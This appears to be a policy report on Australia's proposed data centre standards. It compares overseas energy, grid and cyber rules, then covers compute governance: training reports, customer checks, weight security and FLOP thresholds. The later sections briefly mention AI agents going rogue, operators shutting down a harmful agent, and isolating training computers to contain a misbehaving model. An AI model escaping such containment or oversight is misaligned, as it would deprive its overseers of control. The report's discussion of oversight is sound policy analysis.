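Data centres would have to actively support workforce training. In *How Australia's data centre reforms could reshape workforce obligations* (2026), the law firm Pinsent Masons expects the government to seek lasting employment commitments too, perhaps as conditions of a licence or approval. It points out that the energy and water duties will increase demand for specialists who are already scarce. Apprenticeships would take a few years to ease that shortage. Unless the law sets a minimum, sponsoring a careers day could satisfy the duty to "support" training, just as funding 200 apprentices would.

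### Projects already under way

A developer may have chosen a site, ordered equipment and signed contracts years before its data centre opens. The consultation paper considers how the standards should apply to projects that are not yet operational when the law starts. It floats three options, which the government could combine:

- Developers above a size threshold would submit a compliance plan at a reasonable point in the project.
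- The law would oblige them to confirm that they have the necessary approvals.
- Requirements would vary with how much influence a company has over the building and running of the facility.

A compliance plan for the imaginary site might name the wind farm the site will contract with, its battery, its source of cooling water and the date each will be ready. A plan suits a half-built project because it leaves room to negotiate over what the developer can still change. But it's easy to fill with promises, so it needs deadlines and a penalty for missing them. The third option would help a co-location operator that can't control how efficiently its tenants use their machines, but it could encourage companies to structure projects so that nobody appears to be in charge.

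The AEMC advised against applying its proposed energy rules retroactively, and warned that doing so would probably require changes to the National Electricity Law. But exempting everything already planned would leave out many of the sites behind the forecast growth in demand. It would also reward developers for rushing to open before the start date.

Even new projects will have time before the energy rules take effect. The AEMC estimates that its full package will take 24 to 36 months once the process starts, although data centres might begin surrendering certificates after about a year. A new wind farm can take longer to plan and build than a data centre, so the design lets operators catch up later through "make-good" arrangements and may let them use certificates from existing generators in the meantime.

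### Who would enforce the standards?

Some of the energy duties would be fairly easy to enforce. The Clean Energy Regulator, a federal agency, could compare a site's metered consumption with the certificates its operator had surrendered. In the AEMC design, the Australian Energy Regulator would check firm contracts and AEMO would keep the register. But if governments relied only on changes to the market rules, the only sanctions would be the existing civil penalties and curtailment. The AEMC warns that these may be inadequate.

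None of these agencies is an obvious choice to judge a data centre's use of recycled water, its local consultation or its apprenticeships. In recommendation 25 of its final report, in November 2026, parliament's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence proposed a licensing scheme that could bring these duties together. The scheme would enforce standards on power, water and location, and data centres would have to provide their own power.

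A licence would continue after construction, so the issuer could check every year whether the operator was keeping its promises, and tighten or suspend the licence if not. Planning consent is less suited to this because councils and planning departments mostly deal with a project before it opens. But suspending the licence of a working data centre could take banks and hospitals offline, and the operator would know the government was reluctant to do it. The scheme would therefore need smaller penalties that the regulator would be willing to use.

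The committee's recommendation does not bind the government. The committee did not choose who would issue licences. A new or existing federal regulator could issue them, or the states could do so under a common national standard. The Office of AI could not issue them in its current form because it has no power over companies. The committee also left open who would need a licence. If only the building's operator needed one, an AI developer that rented the whole building would have no direct duties under the scheme. Piper Alderman notes that the committee also did not settle how a licence would fit with planning approvals.

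Whoever enforces the standards will need reliable figures. The Australian Academy of Science's *Submission* to the September consultation asks for frequent public reporting of energy use, water use and emissions in a standard, machine-readable form. The Academy's *Submission* to the Senate inquiry also asked for independent assurance, and said the government should not consider proposals that fail to meet its expectations. Annual totals for a site would give away fairly little, though operators may object that detailed figures reveal commercial secrets.

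### Public computing capacity and a levy

If the government follows the committee's suggestion to make significant projects reserve computing capacity for public use, the Academy wants researchers to get access on merit and on favourable terms.

A 5% share of the imaginary site would be worth having, but the rule would need to specify more than a percentage. Otherwise, the operator could offer its oldest chips, or only the hours when paying customers don't want them. At a co-location site, the operator may own no chips at all, so the duty would have to apply to its tenants. The government would also have to decide who pays for the electricity, and who chooses between projects when, for example, a climate model and a cancer study need the chips in the same week.

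The Australian Academy of Science's *Data centres alone won't make Australia an AI nation* also proposes a 2.5% levy on companies' revenue, modelled on the levies that farmers pay for rural research. Separately, the Academy wants the government to invest $200 million a year in high-performance computing for ten years. The levy would raise that much if the companies' revenue subject to it totalled $8 billion a year.

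The comparison with farming is imperfect because farmers' levies pay for research that farmers can use, whereas an American cloud company might see public supercomputers as competition. A levy on revenue can also count the same money several times. Suppose an AI provider earns $100 from a customer and pays $40 of it to a cloud company, which pays $10 to the owner of the building. A 2.5% levy on all three would collect $3.75, while a company that did everything itself would pay $2.50. Letting companies deduct payments to other levied companies would fix this. The law would also have to specify whether a Sydney data centre's earnings from customers in Singapore count.

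The committee recommended that the government consider ways to share the economic gains from AI companies and data centres, but the Academy complained that it offered no concrete solutions. The committee was firmer about creative work, and wanted companies that train models in Australia to pay for Australian content. In a dissenting report, Senator Pocock argued that companies should have to seek permission first and that copyright law should stay unchanged for three years. Either approach could affect whether companies build training sites in Australia, but neither would fund the public computers that the Academy wants.

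## What have other countries required of data centres, and with what effect?

The Australian government has claimed to be the first to bring its requirements for data centres into a single national framework. It may well be the first to combine them, since other governments have mostly dealt with one problem at a time, through energy, grid or cyber security law, and none of the best-known schemes covers power, water, local consultation and skills together. But most of the individual duties aren't new. Germany put efficiency limits for data centres into national law in 2023, and Ireland adopted a rule very similar to the net-generator rule in December 2025, both before Australia had published a bill.

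| Rule | Smallest site covered | Main duty | If an operator does not comply | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU reporting rule | 500 kW of IT equipment | Report energy, water and heat figures every year | Penalties vary by member state | In force since 2024 |
| German Energy Efficiency Act | 300 kW | Meet efficiency limits and reuse heat | Fines of up to €100,000 for some breaches | Enacted in November 2023 |
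| Irish connection policy | About 10 MW for the full duties | Provide generation and new renewable supply | No grid connection | Adopted in December 2025 |
| Texas Senate Bill 6 | 75 MW | Commit money upfront and accept emergency power cuts | No grid connection | Law since June 2025 |
| UK cyber security bill | 1 MW of IT equipment, or 10 MW at an in-house site | Manage security risks and report incidents | Fines of up to £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover | Still a bill in September 2026 |
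| New York executive order | 50 MW | Wait for the state to study the impacts | No state environmental permit | Signed in July 2026, for up to a year |

### Rules on energy and water use

The EU began by requiring data centres to report their energy and water use. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) covers data centres with at least 500 kW of IT equipment, whereas Australia's standards would start at a connection capacity of 30 MW. By 15 May each year, operators must send the previous year's figures to a European database, including total energy use, the IT equipment's share of it, water use, reused heat and renewable power. The regulation sets no minimum or maximum for any of these.

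The public sees only national and EU totals from the database, because the Commission and member states must keep each site's figures confidential. The parent directive requires operators to publish information about their own sites, except for trade secrets. A town may therefore be unable to find out how much water its local data centre uses.

That should change in August 2027, when the database is due to issue the first public labels. Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026) compares them to the energy labels on household appliances. Each site will get a grade from A to G for water usage effectiveness and another for power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is:

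PUE = total energy used by the data centre ÷ energy used by its IT equipment

A site with a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.5 uses half a unit of energy on cooling and other overheads for every unit that reaches the computers. According to the National Law Review's *European Commission Advances Data Center Sustainability Ratings* (2026), an A rating requires a PUE of 1.15 or less, and any site above 1.9 gets a G. For water, an A requires 0.1 litres per kilowatt-hour or less, and a site that uses more than 1 litre gets a G.

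The Commission published the final labelling rules on 21 September 2026, and the European Parliament and the member states then had two months to object. It also opened a consultation on minimum performance standards, which runs until 14 December. These standards would be the EU's first limits for data centres, and Mondaq reports that the Commission expects to adopt them in the second quarter of 2027. By then, the EU will have collected data for about three years. Australia plans to legislate without comparable data, which is faster but makes it harder to tell which limits would be demanding.

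Germany went further on its own. As enacted, its Energy Efficiency Act requires data centres that open from July 2026 to reach a PUE of 1.2 within two years. Older sites must reach 1.5 by July 2027 and 1.3 by July 2030. Operators also have to cover half their electricity use with renewable power from 2024 and all of it from 2027. (The Commission's own assessment of EU data centres lists looser limits for new sites, but it cites a draft of the act.)

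Of Germany's duties, only the one on waste heat has no Australian equivalent. New sites that open from July 2026 must reuse 10% of their energy as heat, and those that open from July 2028 must reuse 20%. The hypothetical 120 MW site in the previous section draws 96 MW on average, so under the 20% rule it would need customers for about 19 MW of heat all year round. That is feasible next to a city's district heating network, and the act waives the duty in some cases where no network will take the heat. Few buildings in Sydney are connected to such networks, so most new sites there would receive waivers under the same rule.

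The German fines are small for a business of this size. If the imaginary site paid €100 per MWh, its yearly electricity bill would be about €84 million, and the maximum fine would be roughly 0.1% of that. The cost of wasted electricity gives an operator a much stronger reason to improve its PUE.

### Rules to protect the grid

Ireland has had the most acute problem. Data centres' share of its electricity demand rose from 5% in 2015 to 21% in 2023, and they accounted for 85% of the growth in demand, according to the consultation page of the energy regulator, CRU, *Review of Large Energy Users Connection Policy* (2025). In November 2021 the regulator told the grid companies to offer a data centre a connection only if doing so was consistent with the electricity system's needs. The regulator said it did not want a moratorium, but the law firm William Fry's *CRU publishes long awaited final policy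 on data centre connections* says the criteria were strict enough to amount to one.

The replacement policy of 12 December 2025 reopened the door on conditions. DLA Piper's *New Irish Large Energy Users Connection Policy* (2026) sets out the main ones for data centres above 10 MVA, a unit that for these sites is close to a megawatt:

- The site must be able to provide new dispatchable generation, meaning generation that it can turn on when needed, on site or nearby.
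- New renewable generation must cover at least 80% of the site's annual demand.
- The grid companies must consider whether the location is short of capacity.

The imaginary site would need about 673,000 MWh of new renewable generation a year in Ireland, compared with 841,000 MWh under the Australian proposal. But the Irish policy is stricter about supply on calm evenings, when wind and solar generate little. An Australian operator could meet part of its firming duty with contracts, while an Irish one has to provide a power source. *New data centres must generate and supply electricity to wider market* (The Irish Times, 2025) reports that the Irish operator must also supply the wider market. A gas plant is the obvious way to do this at scale, so Ireland may get a more secure grid but higher emissions.

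Ireland's new connection policy covers all new applications from data centres and no other kind of customer, according to Arthur Cox's *New connection policy for data centres in Ireland* (2025). Existing data centres keep their connections on the old terms.

Texas's Senate Bill 6, enacted in June 2025, applies to any electricity customer with a demand of 75 MW or more, including data centres and cryptocurrency mines. Before connecting, these customers must make upfront financial commitments, show that they control their site and disclose any backup generation, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The financial commitments are meant to keep other customers from paying for power lines to a data centre that never opens. In March 2026 the state's utility commission published detailed draft rules for connection, which Greenberg Traurig's *Texas Senate Bill 6 Update* (2026) describes as imposing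 substantial financial obligations.

The law also lets the grid operator, ERCOT, cut off large customers in an emergency. The first test involved a data centre that wanted to share a site with a power plant. In July 2026 the commission refused to cap the cuts at the plant's capacity, according to White & Case's *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers* (2026). For example, ERCOT could order a 200 MW data centre that takes the output of a 150 MW plant next door to cut more than 150 MW, even though its owner might argue that 150 MW is all the supply it has taken from everyone else.

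Ireland and Texas enforce their rules mainly through the grid connection, which gives them less leverage once a site is open. If an Irish data centre's wind farm fails five years after the site opens, the authorities need some other sanction.

### Cyber security duties

Britain designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in September 2024, alongside services such as energy and water. With the designation, the government promised help during a serious incident but placed no new legal duties on operators.

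The UK's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, introduced in Parliament in November 2025, would regulate data centres as essential services. Operators would have to manage risks to their systems, notify the regulator within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident and send a full report within 72 hours. The bill aims to do more than stop hackers, and the UK government illustrates the need with an outage that disrupted patient care and cost a hospital trust £1.4 million in unplanned technology spending. The government also says 62% of large British businesses rely on data centre services.

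The House of Commons passed the bill in June 2026 and sent it to the Lords. It had not become law by 10 September, according to Gowling WLG's *Data and Cyber School* (2026). Once it passes, the duties will start only after ministers make secondary legislation and write codes of practice (Gowling WLG, *Regulating data centres*, 2026). The EU's NIS2 directive already imposes comparable duties on data centres, so Britain is catching up.

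### Pauses on construction

New York has paused permitting for some large data centres before writing its rules for them. On 14 July 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first statewide moratorium on large data centres in the United States. According to Beveridge & Diamond's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026), the order tells the state's environment department to pause its review of incomplete permit applications from sites that can use at least 50 MW. Meanwhile, another department will study the environmental impact of data centres in general. Developers with complete applications can apparently carry on.

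The state legislature had passed a stricter bill in June, by 44 votes to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly. It would stop new permits for a year for sites with a peak load above 20 MW, according to its sponsor's announcement, *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium* (New York State Senate).

New York has few data centres (Izaguirre, *New York, a state without nearly any data centers, becomes first*, 2026), but many are planned. Requests in the state's grid queue totalled nearly 12,000 MW in May 2026, of which more than 8,000 MW arrived in 2025 (Linklaters, *New York becomes first U.S. state to impose a statewide data center*, 2026). The pause could delay a $19.4 billion project in Genesee County if the project still needs certain state permits, a member of the governor's staff told Axios (*N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive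 order*, 2026). In June, Arizona took the milder step of suspending new sales tax breaks for data centres for three years.

US Senator Bernie Sanders has called for a national moratorium on new AI data centres, which Congress has not adopted. His reasons include concerns about AI itself, especially its effects on jobs and the concentration of power, while New York's order is about the environment and the grid. A state worried about its grid can lift a pause once it has new power lines and fair charges, but the conditions for ending a pause meant to slow down AI are much less clear.

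### Where AI comes into the rules

The rules in the table apply to data centres based on their power demand and, in Britain, also on whether they serve outside customers. No duty in them depends on whether a data centre runs AI. Australia's plan to attach conditions on AI training to the same framework would therefore depart from these rules.

The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), proposed on 3 June, mentions AI, but mostly to get more of it built in Europe. It aims to triple the EU's data centre capacity in five to seven years and reduce dependence on foreign cloud companies. It would create "acceleration zones" where permits take at most 12 months, according to Legal 500's *Data Centres: A New Frontier For Regulation* (2026). It would also use the new A to G ratings to identify sustainable data centres, so a good rating could bring a developer a real benefit,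 which the Commission admits the reporting rule does not.

The act is some way from becoming law, and the European Parliament has not yet settled its position. According to Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026), two members presented a draft report on 11 November 2026 and want officials to inform local communities before the zones are chosen, and those communities to benefit directly. Norway, which is outside the EU, is considering ideas closer to those of Australia's parliamentary committee, including licences for data centres and auctions for grid access.

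### Did operators obey the EU's reporting rule?

Many EU data centres apparently did not report, at least at first. The European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025), written by consultants, counted reports from 770 of an estimated 2,199 data centres, or 35%. In Germany 73% of sites reported, and in France 50%. In Ireland, 18 of 123 sites reported, or 15%, although data centres use a larger share of electricity there than in any other EU country. Six member states had no usable data.

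The 35% is a rough guide to compliance because both the 770 and the 2,199 include sites that had no duty to report. Only 608 of the 770 were known to be above the 500 kW threshold. If, say, half of the 2,199 were above it, the compliance rate would be about 55%. But the estimate of 2,199 may miss some sites, because it relies heavily on a directory that operators join voluntarily and no member state could supply a full count of its data centres.

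Some operators were reluctant to report, and co-location operators often lacked figures because their tenants owned the machines and the data. Germany and the Netherlands also sent their data late, and Ireland struggled to set up a collection system. In April 2025 the Government of Ireland's *Data Centre Energy and Sustainability Performance Reporting Obligations* (2025) reported that the country was still writing the parent directive into national law.

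Some of the figures that operators did report look wrong. The average site reported about 17 MW of IT capacity and 15.5 million kilowatt-hours of IT energy use in the year, but 17 MW running all year would use about 150 million kilowatt-hours. Either the typical site used only about a tenth of its capacity, which is hard to believe, or some operators entered the wrong units. The consultants considered the data from 77% of the sites reliable. They were preparing a proposal for an automatic check when data is entered, which would catch many of these mistakes.

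Germany's better result may be partly due to its own act, which required data centres of 300 kW or more to report and set fines for those that didn't. Germany also has the EU's largest data centre industry, with well-organised trade associations, which may have contributed.

### Construction after restrictions in Ireland and Singapore

Electricity use by Ireland's data centres kept growing after the country restricted new connections in 2021. Their share of metered electricity rose from 14% that year to 22% in 2024, according to Ireland's Central Statistics Office, mainly because developers with existing contracts kept building and filling their sites. A limit on new connections takes years to affect demand, and Australia should expect the same delay if it exempts projects already under way.

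The restrictions probably blocked some investment. In August 2024, for example, a Dublin council refused Google permission for a new data centre, citing the lack of grid capacity and of significant on-site renewable generation. But it's hard to say how much investment Ireland lost because of the restrictions. Its electricity prices jumped after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and much of the investment in AI went to the United States, where power and land were easier to find. Both would have reduced Ireland's share even without the restrictions. The grid was also short of capacity, so some of the blocked projects could not have opened on time under any policy.

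Singapore is a clearer case of companies moving. It stopped approving new data centres in 2019, when they used around 7% of its electricity. It reopened in 2022 with a small competition that judged bids partly on energy efficiency, and awarded about 80 MW to four bidders the following year. Meanwhile, many developers went to Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait, which grew from a minor market into one of Asia's fastest-growing data centre hubs.

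Here too, the pause was one cause among several. Johor has cheaper land and electricity, its government courted the industry, and demand for AI computing took off just as the pause ended. Singapore is so short of land that some of this growth would have gone to Johor anyway. Still, Johor was attractive largely because it is close enough to serve Singapore's customers, which suggests that the pause moved at least part of the demand. This may have been worse for the climate than no pause, since Malaysia burns much more coal for its electricity than Singapore does.

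The closest Australian parallel to Johor is probably Queensland, which could serve customers in Sydney and has kept the right to use coal and gas.

### Bills and efficiency

The rules in Ireland and Texas are too recent to have changed household bills much, because few of the data centres they cover have opened. Brown, Gerbas and Irvin (2025) report in *How New Law Transforms Large-Load Power Projects In Texas* that large customers' requests to connect to the Texas grid rose from 56,000 MW to 205,000 MW in about a year, with data centres making up 70% of the total in October 2025. Requests rose while the new law was passing and taking effect, so strict rules evidently did not deter developers. But 205,000 MW is more than twice the Texas grid's record demand. Many of these projects will never be built, and some developers may have applied early, before the new charges applied.

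Even with more time, it would be hard to judge the effect of these requirements from utility bills. The New York bill's sponsor says utility bills have risen for residents near data centres in Virginia and Georgia, but gas prices, storm damage and the replacement of old power lines also raise bills, often in the same years. A fair test of the Texas law would have to compare what households pay for the grid with what they would have paid if data centres had made no upfront commitments.

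The EU has a baseline for data centre efficiency but no trend yet. In the first reports, data centres used on average about 1.28 times as much energy as their IT equipment alone. This is better than the 1.5 Germany will require of older sites in 2027 but worse than the 1.2 it requires of new ones. The real average may be higher, because operators with poor figures had a reason not to report them.

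If the number falls in later years, the reporting rule will not be the only cause. Operators representing 90% of Europe's data centre capacity had already joined a voluntary pact, which set a PUE target of 1.3 for new sites in cool climates by 2025. New buildings are also usually more efficient than old ones, so the average improves as the industry grows. Germany's limit for new sites should eventually provide a better test, since researchers can compare German data centres with similar ones across the border. Operators have two years to comply, so the first useful results will come in 2028 at the earliest, after Australia plans to have legislated.

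## Can rules on data centres make AI safer?

The energy, water and grid duties described so far would not stop someone from training a dangerous model in a data centre. Some researchers think data centres are among the best places to regulate AI itself. Their approach, compute governance, uses the chips and buildings that AI depends on to find out who is developing powerful models and to set conditions on that work. Australia's proposed conditions on AI training follow this approach, though they are much less developed than its energy rules.

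### Why compute attracts regulators

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) sets out the standard argument for governing AI through compute. AI development needs data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and hard to take back, while compute comes from physical chips that someone has to make, ship, house and power. Large training runs are detectable because they need thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. Compute is also excludable, meaning that a government can keep a particular buyer from getting the chips. Officials can measure it by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the time they run. A handful of companies control the main steps in making the chips, and only one, ASML in the Netherlands, builds the machines that print the finest circuits.

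Some governments can use these properties better than others. The United States can restrict exports because American companies design most AI chips. Australia doesn't have that control over chip supply, but it can refuse a site, a grid connection or permission to train. Detection also has limits. Sastry and colleagues concede that most large data centres contain general-purpose hardware, so an analyst can't tell from a satellite image of a big building whether anyone is training AI inside.

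By regulating compute, a government can also act before a model exists. Once trained, a model can run on relatively few chips, so officials would struggle to find every copy, especially if the developer has published the model or someone has stolen it. Sastry and colleagues add that a model could do harm while only its developer's staff are using it, before any rule on products for sale applies. They don't think governing compute is enough, though, because some specialised models may be dangerous despite needing little compute.

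### Reports and identity checks

Under a reporting rule, a developer tells a government agency how much compute any training run above a set size will use, where it will take place, and the results of its safety tests. This reduces the risk that a company releases a powerful model before outsiders have had a chance to examine it. The burden is small because, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out, only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. The paper also argues that a compute threshold can trigger an audit before the run starts.

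The agency mostly has to rely on the compute figures that developers report. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares three jurisdictions and finds that none has an independent technical way to verify them. A second report from the data centre operator would help, because operators already know how much compute each customer uses. For example, a developer might report a run of 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, while the operator's records show that it rented 50,000 chips for 60 days. If each chip can do 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and the run used 40% of that capacity, the total was about 10²⁶ FLOP, and the agency has good reason to question the developer's figure. This check doesn't work when the developer owns the data centre, as several of the largest developers do.

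Reporting also creates a security risk, because an agency that knew every company's training plans would be an attractive target for spies. Sastry and colleagues warn that a reporting rule could expose the information it was meant to protect.

Under identity-check rules, cloud companies, which rent out computers over the internet, must confirm who a customer is before a large rental, much as a bank does before opening an account. They must also report unusually large jobs to the regulator. This makes it harder for a criminal group or a sanctioned state to rent chips that it isn't allowed to buy. The checks also help after an incident, because if investigators trace a harmful AI agent (a model that takes actions on a computer) to a data centre, the operator can shut down the agent and identify the customer.

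A determined customer could use a front company, or split a job among several providers so that none of them sees anything unusual. The cloud company can't easily tell what a job is for, because the chips process very basic instructions and inspecting customers' data closely enough to make sense of it would seriously invade their privacy. Sastry and colleagues hope for monitoring methods that reveal the general type of work without its content, but those were still a research problem when they wrote.

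### Protecting the weights

A model's parameters, also called its weights, are stored as a file. Anyone who steals the file gets the model without paying to train it and can strip out its safeguards. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the research organisation RAND described five security levels, each defined by the attackers it should stop. The lowest level should stop amateurs, the middle one should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, and the highest should stop the best-resourced operations of the most capable states. RAND thought companies would probably need help from national security agencies to reach the top level.

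A law could require a developer or data centre operator to prove to an auditor that it meets a given level of security. Security measures include controlling who can touch the machines and limiting how fast data can leave them. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, fills 2 terabytes and takes about four and a half hours to copy over a connection of 1 gigabit per second. If the operator caps outgoing traffic at 10 megabits per second, copying the model takes more than 18 days, which gives the security team time to notice.

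Good Ancestors Policy, an Australian organisation that works on AI risk, warned the Department of Home Affairs that attackers could target data centres that train or run general-purpose models. Running a model requires its weights, so a 10 MW site that only runs the model for customers could hold the same weights as the 500 MW site that trained it. Australia's standards would exempt the smaller site. A thief could also bypass both sites by targeting an employee's account in another country. Security duties therefore need to cover the weights wherever the developer puts them, including outside data centres.

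Securing a model's weights mainly reduces the risk of theft, and does not make the model honest or reliable. But some of the same measures help contain a model that misbehaves. For example, it is much harder for an AI agent to break into someone else's systems if the training computers have no open connection to the internet.

### What happened to the American rules

The US federal government tried reporting, identity checks and security requirements between 2023 and 2025 and kept very little of them.

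President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 told companies to report to the Commerce Department if they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. They had to describe how they protected the weights and share the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³. Companies also had to report the location and total computing power of any very large cluster, meaning a group of linked computers that can work as one. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, this rule applied to clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second with network links faster than 100 gigabits per second.

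In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring American cloud companies to verify the identities of foreign customers and report those that trained large models. In September it proposed another requiring quarterly reports from developers and cluster owners. It had finalised neither when President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office.

Biden had announced two further measures in his last days as president. An order of 14 January 2025 offered federal land for AI data centres to companies that would accept conditions on clean power, site security and government evaluation of their models. The order is probably the closest American precedent for Australia's training conditions. The other measure, the AI diffusion rule, restricted exports of advanced chips and of the weights of the most powerful unpublished models. It also set security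 requirements for companies that wanted to operate large numbers of chips abroad. The Trump administration dropped the diffusion rule in May 2025, days before companies had to comply, and revoked the order on federal land in July. Its AI Action Plan, published the same month, did call for new technical standards for high-security data centres, but these were for military and intelligence use.

Because the reporting duty lasted less than 15 months, there is little evidence of how well it worked. No publicly known model had clearly passed 10²⁶ FLOP by the time it ended. The more useful lesson for Australia is that a duty set out in an act would be harder to end, because Parliament would have to vote to repeal it. Biden had based the US duty on emergency economic powers from 1950, and his successor needed only a signature to end it.

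California made part of this idea law in September 2025. Its law applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. These developers must report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency office, and the largest must also publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including how they secure unreleased weights. The law places no duties on data centres. At the federal level, the Trump administration still preferred voluntary commitments in 2026. Around the end of September, Trump rejected new federal rules and signed an accord with leading AI companies on internal risk controls and external audits, according to *Trump backs AI self-policing as Australia moves to mandate incident reports* (2026), a digest from the Australian think tank ASPI.

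### Australia's conditions on training

In a September 2026 consultation paper, the Australian government considered what a company should have to do in return for permission to train frontier AI in Australia. According to Mondaq, laboratories "authorised" to do large-scale training could have to meet minimum safety and security expectations and disclose certain incidents to Australian authorities. The government also asked what other information developers should provide. It has not defined large-scale training or decided who would authorise it.

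Incident reports would probably go to both the affected organisation and the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD). ABC News, as relayed by ASPI, reported that the government wants companies to tell both when an AI agent goes rogue. ASD collects foreign signals intelligence and leads the government's work on cyber security, but it currently has no dependable source of such reports. Its head, Abigail Bradshaw, told a parliamentary hearing that ASD was learning of these incidents "largely through media reporting and voluntary conversations", as quoted in Information Age's *'Matter of urgency': Govt wants frontier AI training in Australia*. A prompt report would let the victim fix the weakness and let ASD warn others that have it.

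The Australian Academy of Science wants the duty to cover high-risk training and evaluation of AI agents that takes place in Australia or uses infrastructure there. Including evaluation is better than covering training alone, because an agent can also cause trouble while its developer is testing it. The wording would also cover a foreign developer that rents Australian chips remotely.

Bradshaw also suggested that the government could force companies to give it early access to their newest models, so it could test them and suggest safety improvements. The parliamentary committee later recommended early access for Australian agencies where frontier training takes place in the country, according to Piper Alderman. With a few weeks' notice, ASD could, for example, test whether a new model can break into software that Australian hospitals use, and have any flaws it exploits fixed before the public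 gets the model.

Early access could be hard to negotiate. ASD carries out offensive cyber operations as well as defensive ones, so a developer might hesitate to give it an unreleased model that is good at hacking. The US government might object too, since it treats frontier models as national security assets.

Another of Bradshaw's reasons for wanting training in Australia was that ASD's access to the most advanced models available depends entirely on a digital connection to the United States. Training in Australia would not solve this problem by itself, because a company could train a model in Sydney and move the weights to California the same day. Australia would also need to require that a working copy stay in the country. A data centre that only runs the model would provide the same resilience.

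Companies will accept conditions more readily if they get something in return. An official from the Attorney-General's Department told the same hearing that copyright was the "key concern" of frontier AI companies. In The Strategist's *Compensating creators while unlocking AI training in Australia* (2026), the chief executive of Good Ancestors proposes a training permit to address this concern. A company would pay a fee, let Australian rights holders opt out, comply with the data centre expectations and accept other conditions in the national interest. In exchange, it would get legal certainty that copyright does not restrict its training, and government help to get electricity sooner. The government could adjust the conditions later.

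The same article warns that companies could go to Canada or Japan instead, which limits what the government can ask of them. As with data centre licences, the government would also need milder penalties than withdrawing the permit.

### Megawatts, FLOP, capability or revenue?

To apply conditions to "large-scale" training, the law needs a way to decide which companies and models count. Governments have four main options.

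| Threshold | Example | When officials can know the figure | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection capacity | Australia's proposed tiers at 30 and 100 MW | Before construction | Large runs at smaller sites |
| Training compute | 10²⁵ FLOP in the EU's AI Act; 10²⁶ in California | Before or during training | Dangerous specialised models, and improvements made after training |
| Capability | A test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon | Once there is a model to test | Abilities that the testers fail to bring out |
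| Revenue | $500 million a year for California's stricter duties | After the company has closed its accounts | Well-funded laboratories with nothing on sale |

Capability is closest to what governments worry about, but test results arrive late, and different testers can reach different conclusions about the same model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* defends training compute as a stand-in that officials can apply in advance. Revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is, but a revenue threshold spares small companies that could not afford the paperwork. In California, a developer faces the stricter duties only if it exceeds both the FLOP and the revenue threshold.

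A fixed FLOP threshold goes out of date quickly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that the training compute of frontier systems has doubled about every six months. At that rate it grows tenfold in 20 months, so a threshold that covers only the world's largest model when parliament passes the bill will soon cover dozens. In November 2026 the Australian government instead described frontier AI in words, as the "most sophisticated models" at the cutting edge of current capability. This description won't go out of date, but a company with the world's tenth-best model can't tell from it whether the law applies.

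Megawatts are a poor substitute for FLOP, as a rough calculation shows. Assume that each chip needs 1.4 kW, including its share of cooling and networking, and can do 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, which is close to Nvidia's H100 chip from 2022. Assume also that training uses 40% of that speed, and that the site devotes its whole connection to the run. For a 100 MW site:

100 MW ÷ 1.4 kW ≈ 71,400 chips

71,400 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 2.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second

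10²⁶ ÷ (2.9 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 3.5 million seconds, or about 41 days

A 30 MW site with the same chips would reach 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's threshold, in about 14 days. Newer chips shorten these times. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which data centres began to install in large numbers in 2025, each do roughly 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at the same numerical precision and need perhaps 2 kW, including cooling and networking.

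| Site | 10²⁵ FLOP, H100 | 10²⁶ FLOP, H100 | 10²⁵ FLOP, Blackwell | 10²⁶ FLOP, Blackwell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 MW | 81 days | 810 days | 46 days | 463 days |
| 30 MW | 14 days | 135 days | 8 days | 77 days |
| 100 MW | 4 days | 41 days | 2 days | 23 days |

A site just below 30 MW, which Australia's standards would exempt completely, could exceed California's training-compute threshold in about 11 weeks. Training at lower numerical precision, as some developers now do, could roughly halve that time. Even a 5 MW site could exceed the EU's threshold in a month and a half.

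The gap is less serious for the largest models. If the biggest training run used a little over 10²⁶ FLOP in early 2025 and compute kept doubling every six months, the biggest run would use around 10²⁷ FLOP by the end of 2026. Finishing a run of that size in 100 days would take about 230 MW of Blackwell chips, well above the 100 MW tier. The power tiers would probably cover a company that trains one of the world's leading models from scratch at a single site. They could miss models a generation behind, as well as shorter runs that give an existing model new abilities.

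Some researchers want much lower thresholds than any government has adopted. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) reviews eight proposals for international agreements on AI, four of which specify thresholds. Three of those four would regulate computer clusters by speed, with two starting at 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, or about 0.14 MW and 1.4 MW of H100-type chips. The strictest proposal would regulate anything larger than 16 H100s, which draw about as much power as a few electric cars charging at home. For comparison, Biden's threshold for clusters, 10²⁰ operations per second, equals about 140 MW of H100s or 80 MW of Blackwell chips.

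The 30 MW tier may suit the grid, but the government could apply its training conditions to any run above a FLOP threshold, whatever the size of the site. It could still use grid applications to decide where to look for such runs.

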